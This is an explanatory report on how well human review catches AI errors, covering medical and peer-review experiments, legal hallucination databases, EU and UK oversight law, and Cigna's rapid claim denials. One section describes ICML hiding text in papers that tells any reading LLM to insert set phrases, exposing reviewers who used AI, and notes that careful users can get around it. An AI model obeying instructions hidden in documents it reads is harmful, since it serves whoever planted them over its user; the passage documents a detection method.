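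Qazi and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the treatment group also got two cues:

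- ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests.
- A numeric rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three LLMs from different families. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if that average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the cues may reverse about half of that loss. The comparison is loose because the two trials used different physicians and versions of ChatGPT.

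The score covers all six cases, so it already reflects any good advice that physicians rejected because of a warning. This makes it more convincing than a higher catch rate would be. But half of the recommendations contained errors. With a more reliable AI, there would be fewer errors for the cues to prevent, and physicians could end up doubting good advice more often.

We can't tell from the trial which cue helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because ChatGPT's average accuracy is the same for every case and so can't help a physician decide which recommendation to doubt. The light is a second opinion from other AIs, so it depends on them detecting the error. If they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees a green light and may check less carefully than with no light at all.

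### Marking doubtful passages and showing sources

Highlighting is more specific than a traffic light because it points to the words that may be wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared it with two other designs in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered law school admission questions, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers made the advice right about half the time. When the advice differed from a participant's first answer, people responded as follows:

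| Design | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% |
| Advice with a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Argument that doesn't state the answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting the words to which the model had given a low probability made people reject more wrong advice. They also seemed to reject more right advice, but that difference could be due to chance. The highlighted words aren't necessarily the ones that need checking, because a model can give a word a low probability when a synonym would fit equally well, and can give a high probability to the words of a false claim.

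The reminder was the only design that significantly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. This is surprising, because the word "Verify" made no detectable difference in Skitka's flight simulator. But the reminder didn't have this effect when the same participants estimated the number of beans in a jar. The researchers also made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that one would appear significant by luck, and they warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see all the time.

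Reviews disagree about how much showing an AI's uncertainty helps. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and reported that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists uncertainty displays among the measures with no effect, and describes the results of such interventions as mixed.

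Showing reviewers sources looks more promising than having the AI express doubt, because sources give them evidence from outside the AI. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which sources helped people reject wrong LLM answers, while explanations made people rely on the AI more. Precise references also make errors quicker to find, and in Lijo's model this means fewer errors get through review.

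### Checking a proof instead of reading the code

For some software, a program can do the checking. A developer states exactly what the code must never do, such as read memory that doesn't belong to it. An AI then writes a mathematical proof that the code obeys the rule, and a separate program checks every step. The checker rejects any proof that contains a mistake, so nobody needs to trust the AI or read its reasoning.

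Proofs that software is correct used to take experts years. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct, for example, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

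The reviewer still has to check that the proof covers the right property. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, and the formal rule requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that rule. A proof may also cover only some cases. One of the proofs in Anthropic's project rules out memory errors in single-threaded test programs, but only for inputs up to a set size. Many other AI outputs can't be checked by proof, because they depend on facts that no formal rule can establish, such as whether a patient told the doctor about an allergy.

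### Reviewing fewer outputs with more care

Where a person has to review AI outputs, an organisation can choose which ones they read. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week for 200 outputs, 20 of which contain an error, and an error takes five minutes to find on average, as in Lijo's model. The AI marks 50 outputs as doubtful, including 15 of the 20 with errors.

| What the reviewer reads | Minutes per output | Catch rate in outputs read | Errors that escape |
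|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 outputs | 3 | 45% | 11.0 |
| The 50 doubtful outputs | 12 | 91% | 6.4 |
| 50 outputs picked at random | 12 | 91% | 15.5 |

Reading only the quarter of outputs the AI is least confident about cuts escaped errors by about 40%, but this depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to which outputs are wrong. If that quarter contained less than about half of the errors, skimming everything would catch more.

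Choosing which outputs to review by their stakes can reduce harm even if nobody can predict where the errors are. Suppose that 50 of the outputs are high-stakes and contain five of the errors, and that each of those five does 10 units of harm while an error elsewhere does one. If the reviewer reads only the high-stakes outputs, 15.5 errors escape instead of 11, but the total harm falls from about 36 units to 20. The same reasoning favours reviewing irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, over drafts that someone can still correct.

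The best real-world evidence for this approach comes from the Swedish breast-screening trial, where the AI's risk score determined which examinations got a second reader. The AI also marked the images, which may explain some of the good results.

Targeting sends reviewers the hardest cases, which they may not get right either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered 122 questions that an AI had answered with low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so its low confidence was a useful warning. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right. The gain was only 5.3 points on the questions it had got wrong, and could be due to chance. Difficult cases may therefore need a more expert reviewer. Gaube and colleagues describe having an operator monitor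 individual outputs and a specialist review the borderline ones.

If an organisation stops reading the other 150 outputs, it no longer learns how many errors they contain. It can estimate the number by having someone check a small random sample, which would also show whether the AI's confidence had become a worse guide to which outputs are wrong.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Airport screeners rarely see real weapons, so software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real passengers' bags, then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. An employer could similarly insert known errors into the AI outputs that its staff review. Reviewers would see errors more often, and the employer would learn their catch rate, which it otherwise can't measure.

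Suppose staff review 500 outputs a week and the employer adds 20 with planted errors. If the staff stop 12 of the 20, their catch rate is about 60%. If they also stop three real errors, there were probably about five real errors in total, of which about two got through. Stopping 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. After ten weeks at the same rate, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%.

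It is less clear that planted errors help people catch more real ones. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, but evidence from Caruso and colleagues suggests this is mainly because they object more readily, which would also lead them to override more correct outputs. Reviewers might benefit more from learning which planted errors they missed, because few jobs give them such feedback.

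Planting errors adds little direct work, at 20 extra outputs in 520, but the employer has to remove every planted error that a reviewer misses before anyone acts on it. The errors also have to be realistic, because an employer that plants only obvious ones will overestimate how many real errors its staff catch. Litvak (2026) planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the first batch was too easy to be informative. Litvak had to delete information from the papers as well as insert mistakes.

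### Using a second AI as the checker

Litvak's final test had 100 errors in ten papers. The best of 11 AI systems and settings caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Running the same model several times found no additional errors, so the gain came from differences between the systems.

All seven undetected errors were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and none of the systems flagged its absence. AI checkers were also weak at catching omissions in the medical notes that Fox and colleagues studied.

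The checkers also produced far more comments than there were planted errors. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and all 11 systems together made 3,641. Some were presumably repeats, and others may have identified real problems in the original papers, but Litvak didn't measure how many were wrong. The best system cost about $0.30 per paper, but a person who spent two minutes on each of its comments would need an hour and 42 minutes for the average paper.

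In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether the checker should be a different model from the one that did the work. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, from a different developer, found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. A cheaper model from a third developer did no better than the original.

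Both studies may overstate how well AI checkers complement each other, because the researchers planted the errors. An AI's own mistakes may come from something false that other models have also learned. Song cites research in which, on one set of tests, two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. A checker that looks up each citation in a legal database, or runs the code, depends less on what the models have learned.

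AI checkers can do much better than people at repetitive work. Anthropic's automated permission check, for example, stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

### Which designs have the best evidence?

The ranking below reflects how strong the evidence is that each design reduces errors overall, after allowing for wrongful overrides:

1. Machine-checkable proofs come first because their guarantee is mathematical and doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. They work only for properties that someone can state exactly.
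2. Targeted review has support from a trial with more than 100,000 women and real medical outcomes, although that trial also changed what the radiologists saw.
3. Accuracy reminders combined with a warning for each case improved physicians' overall scores in a randomised trial, but it was small and used written cases.
4. AI checkers catch many planted errors, but researchers have rarely measured how often they object to something correct.
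5. Sources that are quick to check should help in theory, and some experiments support this, but there is little evidence on their overall effect.
6. Planted errors are a good way to measure a catch rate. The evidence that they raise it is indirect.
7. Forced pauses have had more testing than most of the other designs, and the usual result is fewer errors of one kind and more of another.
8. Highlighting uncertain words comes last, because it made people more sceptical without clearly making them more accurate.

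## Do people obey rules to verify AI output or not to use it?

None of these designs helps if people skip the review. Courts are a good place to look for evidence of how often that happens, because lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before AI, the basic check takes minutes, and the penalties are public.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, New York lawyers used ChatGPT to draft court papers and didn't verify the citations. Nine of the cases they cited did not exist, according to *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026). In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. According to the legal AI company Vaquill, he did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that they already had a "gatekeeping role" and must make sure their filings are accurate. The case got national attention. Willison (2025), who writes about software,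 had expected this to protect many lawyers from similar mistakes, but later called that expectation naive.

*Mata* is one of the first entries in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin of the business school HEC Paris started in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 cases from around the world, as Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counts 11 American cases from 2023 and 37 from 2024. The numbers then rose steeply:

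| American cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 524 | 668 |
| By people representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| By lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Cases with a fine | 97 | 58 |
| Referrals for professional discipline | 59 | 21 |

Judges and expert witnesses account for nearly all the others. In Britain, people representing themselves account for 64 of the 100 confirmed or suspected cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), and lawyers for 18. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors.

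In 2025, American courts most often imposed fines of $1,000 to $5,000, and only four fines exceeded $50,000. One lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, which may be a record, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Courts also order lawyers to take training, tell their clients what happened or refund their fees. People without a lawyer often get only a warning. The share of American cases that led to a fine fell from 19% in 2025 to 9% in the first seven months of 2026, although people without a lawyer made up about the same share of cases. Promptly admitting the error seems to help. Feldman found that serious consequences were much less common for lawyers who did so, and more common for those who gave misleading explanations or repeated the error.

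### Do the rising numbers show that sanctions fail?

Rodriguez cites the growing number of cases as evidence that courts' current sanctions don't deter lawyers. Some judges agree, including one in Indiana who wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", as *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) notes. Scientific American describes an undeterred Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented case, promised it wouldn't happen again, and cited more invented cases in the next sentence.

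But the number of recorded cases can rise even if people are checking more carefully. Suppose that lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 100,000 the next, and that the share citing an invented case halves from 1% to 0.5%. The number of faulty briefs still rises from 100 to 500. If courts also catch 40% of them instead of 20%, the recorded cases rise tenfold, from 20 to 200. Somebody who looked only at the database might conclude that the rules had failed.

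AI use has grown quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in almost no complaints filed in Santa Clara County, California, in 2022, but in more than a third of those examined from 2026. More people are also going to court without a lawyer. *Pro Se Automation* reports that their share of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners rose from about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Detection has probably improved too, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. A lawyer who deletes an invented case before filing leaves no public record of it.

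Liu and colleagues provide a rough idea of what would happen if nobody checked. They asked eight versions of ChatGPT, each once the default for free users, to draft the same 92 legal documents. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from about 25% in early versions to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, if errors are independent, an unchecked brief with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one such error. If many people filed these drafts unread, courts would presumably have found far more than a few hundred cases a year. Many users must therefore be checking, using better tools or escaping notice, but the database can't show how many do each.

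To find out how often filings cite invented cases, researchers have to examine filings that nobody has complained about. *A Typology of Typos* (Sobel, Liu and Park, 2026) did this with millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations. One explanation they offer is that people often make citation errors. If ordinary typing errors already make many citations invalid, a few thousand invented by AI would be hard to detect. The result doesn't show that invented cases are rare, but it counts against the idea that they have overrun the courts.

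The problem looks worse in scientific papers than in court filings. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of these. The difference may be partly because scientists have no opposing lawyer with a reason to check their references, but the two studies also used different methods on different kinds of citation.

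The number of court cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. These figures will probably rise as he finds more cases. His database grew by 832 cases between late May and late November, but the quarterly counts suggest that only about 640 of these were new decisions, so he must have added nearly 200 older ones. If the fall is real, it is good news, but it doesn't necessarily mean that more people are obeying the rules. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools.

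No one seems to have directly estimated how much sanctions deter. American courts don't report AI sanctions centrally, and Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* lists the effects of larger penalties and of orders to disclose AI use among the open questions. A court could estimate the effect of a new penalty by looking up every citation in random samples of filings from before and after its introduction, then comparing the change in the error rate with that in a similar court without the penalty.

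### A firm with a policy, training and a second check

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street law firm, had more safeguards than most, but in April 2026 it apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained AI hallucinations. In its letter, the firm said that it had comprehensive policies and training on AI, but that its lawyers had not followed the policies when they prepared the motion, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. A second internal review also missed the errors, PYMNTS reports. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found them.

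Whoever prepared the motion broke the policy, so stricter wording would probably have made no difference. The second reviewers checked the motion, but they either didn't look up the citations or missed the problems when they did. The opposing lawyers had no better access to the law, but they had a strong motive to find mistakes.

One failure doesn't show that the firm's policy is useless, since nobody outside the firm knows how many invented citations it has stopped. Firms without a policy fail too. In the Utah case *Garner v. Kadince*, which Charlotin summarises, an unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT for a petition, and neither responsible lawyer reviewed it before filing. They said they hadn't known anyone had used AI. The firm adopted a policy only after the court demanded an explanation.

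### A ban on trial

The best evidence on whether people obey a rule not to use AI comes from scientific peer review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference that received more than 24,000 papers. Some reviewers were banned from using LLMs at any stage. Others could use an LLM to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper, suggest its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

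Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29% of papers in the main track. The organisers moved a random tenth of the other 16,877 papers to the ban and compared them with the rest:

| | Ban | Limited policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |
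| Quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in length and quality were statistically significant, and both were small. Area chairs, who supervise reviewers, rated the quality of the reviews and tended to rate longer ones higher. The organisers also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who were content with either rule to one of the two, and compared reviews on 940 papers that had a review from each group. Scores and confidence were again almost identical, and reviews under the limited policy were again slightly longer, but this time their quality was no higher.

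Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey that 1,486 reviewers and supervisors completed after the reviews were over, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM. Under the limited policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. The most common were brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%), drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%) and identifying strengths or weaknesses (14.8%).

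These figures don't prove that people obey a ban better than a partial restriction. Most reviewers were not randomly assigned, and those who preferred to use LLMs usually ended up under the limited policy. The true rates could also be higher, because only about 7% of reviewers responded, the best-rated reviewers were over-represented, and the researchers excluded people whom the conference had already caught.

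Pangram, a program that estimates whether text is AI-written, suggests much more AI use. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, it classified 48% of reviews as fully human under the ban and 35% under the limited policy. Pangram makes mistakes, but if it makes them equally often in both groups, the gap shows that the ban changed what reviewers did.

The conclusions we can draw from the trial about harm depend on how much the ban reduced AI use. If the ban made only 13 more reviews in every 100 fully human, as Pangram's results suggest, AI involvement could shift a reviewer's score by up to about half a point, and the trial might well not have detected it. The survey implies a much larger change, since 91.5% of reviewers under the limited policy said they had used an LLM. In that case, AI involvement probably shifts scores by no more than about a tenth of a point. The trial also didn't measure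 whether reviewers missed real flaws in the papers, which is the main harm peer review is supposed to prevent.

### What reviewers said about checking and cheating

Of the reviewers who used an LLM, 83.7% said they had read and verified its output "very carefully" or "extremely carefully". A similar share (82.6%) said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews, though only about half of that group said the same of the minor details. It is hard to know how much weight to give these self-reports. In Biro's experiment, most doctors trusted AI drafts after missing two-thirds of the serious errors in them. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of peer review in which reviewers' confidence did not correlate with the quality of their reviews.

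Kim and colleagues asked reviewers whether any of their LLM use had been inappropriate. Those who admitted to inappropriate or borderline use often blamed excessive workload, lack of time and uncertainty about which uses were appropriate. That uncertainty is understandable, because the limited policy neither clearly allowed nor forbade using an LLM to check whether a paper was technically correct, which 40.7% did under that policy. Another 22.8% had an LLM turn their notes into full text, which could count as either polishing or drafting.

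The policy still mattered to many reviewers. Of those who explained why they had not used an LLM, 61.7% mentioned the policy. Some wanted to keep their own judgement (22.2%), distrusted LLMs (21.5%) or didn't need one (12.2%).

Employees may be less obedient than the reviewers. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policy. Those could include breaches unrelated to checking, such as giving a chatbot confidential data. More than half of employees said they had concealed their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. Concealment is a more direct problem for human review, because a manager who doesn't know that an AI wrote a report has no reason to look for the kinds of mistakes AI makes.

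### Catching people who broke the rules

To detect violations of the ban, ICML hid text in each paper it sent to the reviewers covered by it. The text instructed any LLM that read it to include two particular phrases in its answer. If both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to an LLM. The organisers picked the phrases from a list of about 170,000 and estimated the chance of even one false match among roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. They also checked every match by hand.

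The trap caught 398 reviewers who had submitted papers of their own, and the conference rejected 497 of those papers. It flagged about 1.5% of all reviews under the ban, far below the 22.5% of reviewers who confessed in the survey. Someone who pasted only their own paragraph into a chatbot to improve the English would not have triggered it. Several survey respondents thought the method was already obsolete because newer models and careful users can get around it.

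AI-text detectors can check for many more kinds of AI use, but they also flag reviews that followed the rules. Saha and colleagues, whom Kim and colleagues cite, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews and found that they often misclassified human-written reviews as AI-written when an LLM had only polished them. Suppose 2% of 53,000 reviews broke the rule, and a detector flagged 80% of those and 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag about 850 reviews and wrongly flag about 520, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

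Some groups would face more false accusations than others. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the writing of non-native English speakers. It also cites a study in which paraphrasing cut the detection of AI text from 70.3% to 4.6%, so someone determined to hide their AI use could easily do so. The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. They got a usable estimate of overall AI use only after calibrating detectors on filings with known hallucinations, and a court-wide estimate doesn't prove that a particular lawyer used AI.

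An invented case is much better evidence. Anyone can check whether the case exists, and citing it breaches the lawyer's duty whether or not an AI was involved.

### When are people likely to comply?

The evidence fits the view that people obey these rules when the rule sets a clear boundary, checking takes little effort, others can see violations, and there is enough time. Researchers don't seem to have varied these conditions one at a time, so any answer relies on comparing cases and on self-reports.

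People most readily blame a lack of time. Liu and colleagues list several court cases in which lawyers did so, Sullivan & Cromwell's errors were in an emergency motion, and overloaded reviewers at ICML said the workload had pushed them towards LLMs. Lack of time is also a convenient excuse, but judges sometimes accept it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute.

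A clear boundary helps people who want to obey, such as the ICML reviewers who weren't sure what counted as polishing. It also has to cover people who use AI without realising it, as the English prosecutor may have done. A rule that every citation must exist in a legal database avoids both problems.

Some errors are harder to check for than others. A free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project finds a cited case if it is among the more than 18 million citations in its database. But Hicks (2026) writes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that finding out whether a case supports the point "still takes a careful read". Software can't yet replace that reading. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted in legal briefs, but its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Checking is harder for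 people representing themselves, because they often have no access to commercial databases. Many don't know that AI invents cases, and in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Liu and colleagues complain that courts' guides for them don't mention this problem.

Even when a check is easy, people may skip it if nobody will notice. The lawyers in most of these cases could have looked up their citations in minutes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports a study in which service workers' main reason for not checking AI content was that no one was paying attention to the errors.

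This could become a bigger problem as AI improves, because its remaining errors may be harder for others to see. In February 2026 a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Even a correction may not remove these errors. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version. The lawyer had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases, and the defendants had to object again (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*).

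## Can the law make review more than a signature?

When a loan officer signs off on a computer's refusal, a thoughtless approval looks the same on file as a careful one. That makes it much harder to prove that the officer never really considered the application than to prove that a lawyer cited a case that doesn't exist. Lawmakers have tried several wordings to require more than a signature, and some courts have begun to check whether a real review took place.

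### What the laws demand

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it seriously affects them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, people can generally ask for a human to intervene.

Read literally, the word "solely" lets a bank escape Article 22 by having an employee approve every refusal. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) closed part of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA supplied the score and the bank made the decision, but a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The court held that producing the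 score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work between a scorer and a lender (Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). The court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, so people are protected even if they never invoke it (Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*).

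The court asked how much the lender's decision depended on the score, which is a better test than whether a person took part. But a lender who nearly always follows a score isn't necessarily careless, because a careful lender would usually follow an accurate score too. Overriding scores at random could also make a lender look more independent without helping anyone.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 tightened the definition of review but required it less often. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. But the general restriction on solely automated decisions now covers only those that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant automated decisions, organisations must offer safeguards, including human intervention for people who ask for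 it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing an output and stopping the system. The article names automation bias but requires only that overseers be able "to remain aware" of it. Awareness may not be enough, since teaching students about automation errors only partly helped in Skitka's flight simulator.

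The strictest part of Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The word "separately" matters because the hospital nurses who double-checked medicines almost never did so independently. However, EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate for policing, border control or asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

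None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says how companies should carry out this oversight or how authorities should enforce it. The Act does provide for fines, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

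Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it for medical reasons. In California, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse or change a request for care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, sign such refusals. Using internal documents, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month.

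At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 people full-time for the two months.

The doctors used a system named PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which picks out claims whose diagnosis isn't one that Cigna's policies accept for the treatment. The system is much simpler than modern AI, and Cigna (2025) denies in its answer to a lawsuit that PxDx is even an "algorithm". But the doctors had the same job as any reviewer of automated output.

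Cigna also disputes the reporting. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarises its case, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says PxDx speeds up payment for covered care, and that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial.

When patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, the company argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide, because doctors used the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also found that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even provide oversight, let alone make the decision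 that California law reserves for them. A judge must assume at this stage of a case that the allegations are true, so the ruling interprets the rules but doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

The patients lost their claim for the unpaid benefits. According to Cigna, they couldn't identify anything in their insurance plans that required it to pay. The remaining claims concern how Cigna made the decisions. A court could therefore find the review unlawful without finding that it hurt anyone, since a doctor who spent ten minutes on each insurance claim might have denied many of the same ones.

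Cigna says its doctors would reverse a denial on appeal if they received information showing the care was necessary. But the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. At that rate, patients would have appealed about 600 of the 300,000 denials.

The lawsuit is moving slowly. Another patient dropped out in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to apply to represent everyone affected. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. One of the remaining patients is suing over a denial from February 2018, so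 he would wait nearly ten years for a trial.

### Are legislators asking for the impossible?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that better enforcement wouldn't solve the problem. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and sorted them into three groups:

| What the policy does | Number | Example | Green's objection |
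|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | Agencies can get around it with token human involvement |
| Stresses human discretion | 14 | Court rulings that let judges depart from a risk score | People often override the algorithm when it is right |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines the term, and the usual ingredients don't reliably help |

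Those ingredients are the authority to override the algorithm, an understanding of how it works, and attention to all the relevant information. Green points out that most judges and caseworkers can already override the algorithm, that explanations of how it works can make people trust wrong advice more, and that people tend to focus on whatever the algorithm emphasises.

Green then argues that these policies can do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use. For example, in *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green thinks this reasoning is circular. There is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court has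 to ask whether the score is good enough, which it can't establish by pointing to judges' discretion.

The evidence only partly supports Green's first claim, that people can't oversee algorithms. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did override an algorithm badly. But Allegheny County's screeners coped fairly well with faulty scores, as Green acknowledges, and in the later Colorado trial, children had fewer injuries when social workers could see a score. It seems fairer to conclude that some people can oversee some algorithms, and that an agency can't know whether its own staff can until it tests them.

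This correction doesn't undermine Green's second claim, because an untested review can reassure the public whether or not it works. But his supporting examples don't show how often governments adopt an algorithm they would have rejected without the promise of human review.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. That person is usually the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

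Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that facial recognition hadn't failed and "what failed was a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. By Green's account, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors, not the detective, had chosen to put it into use.

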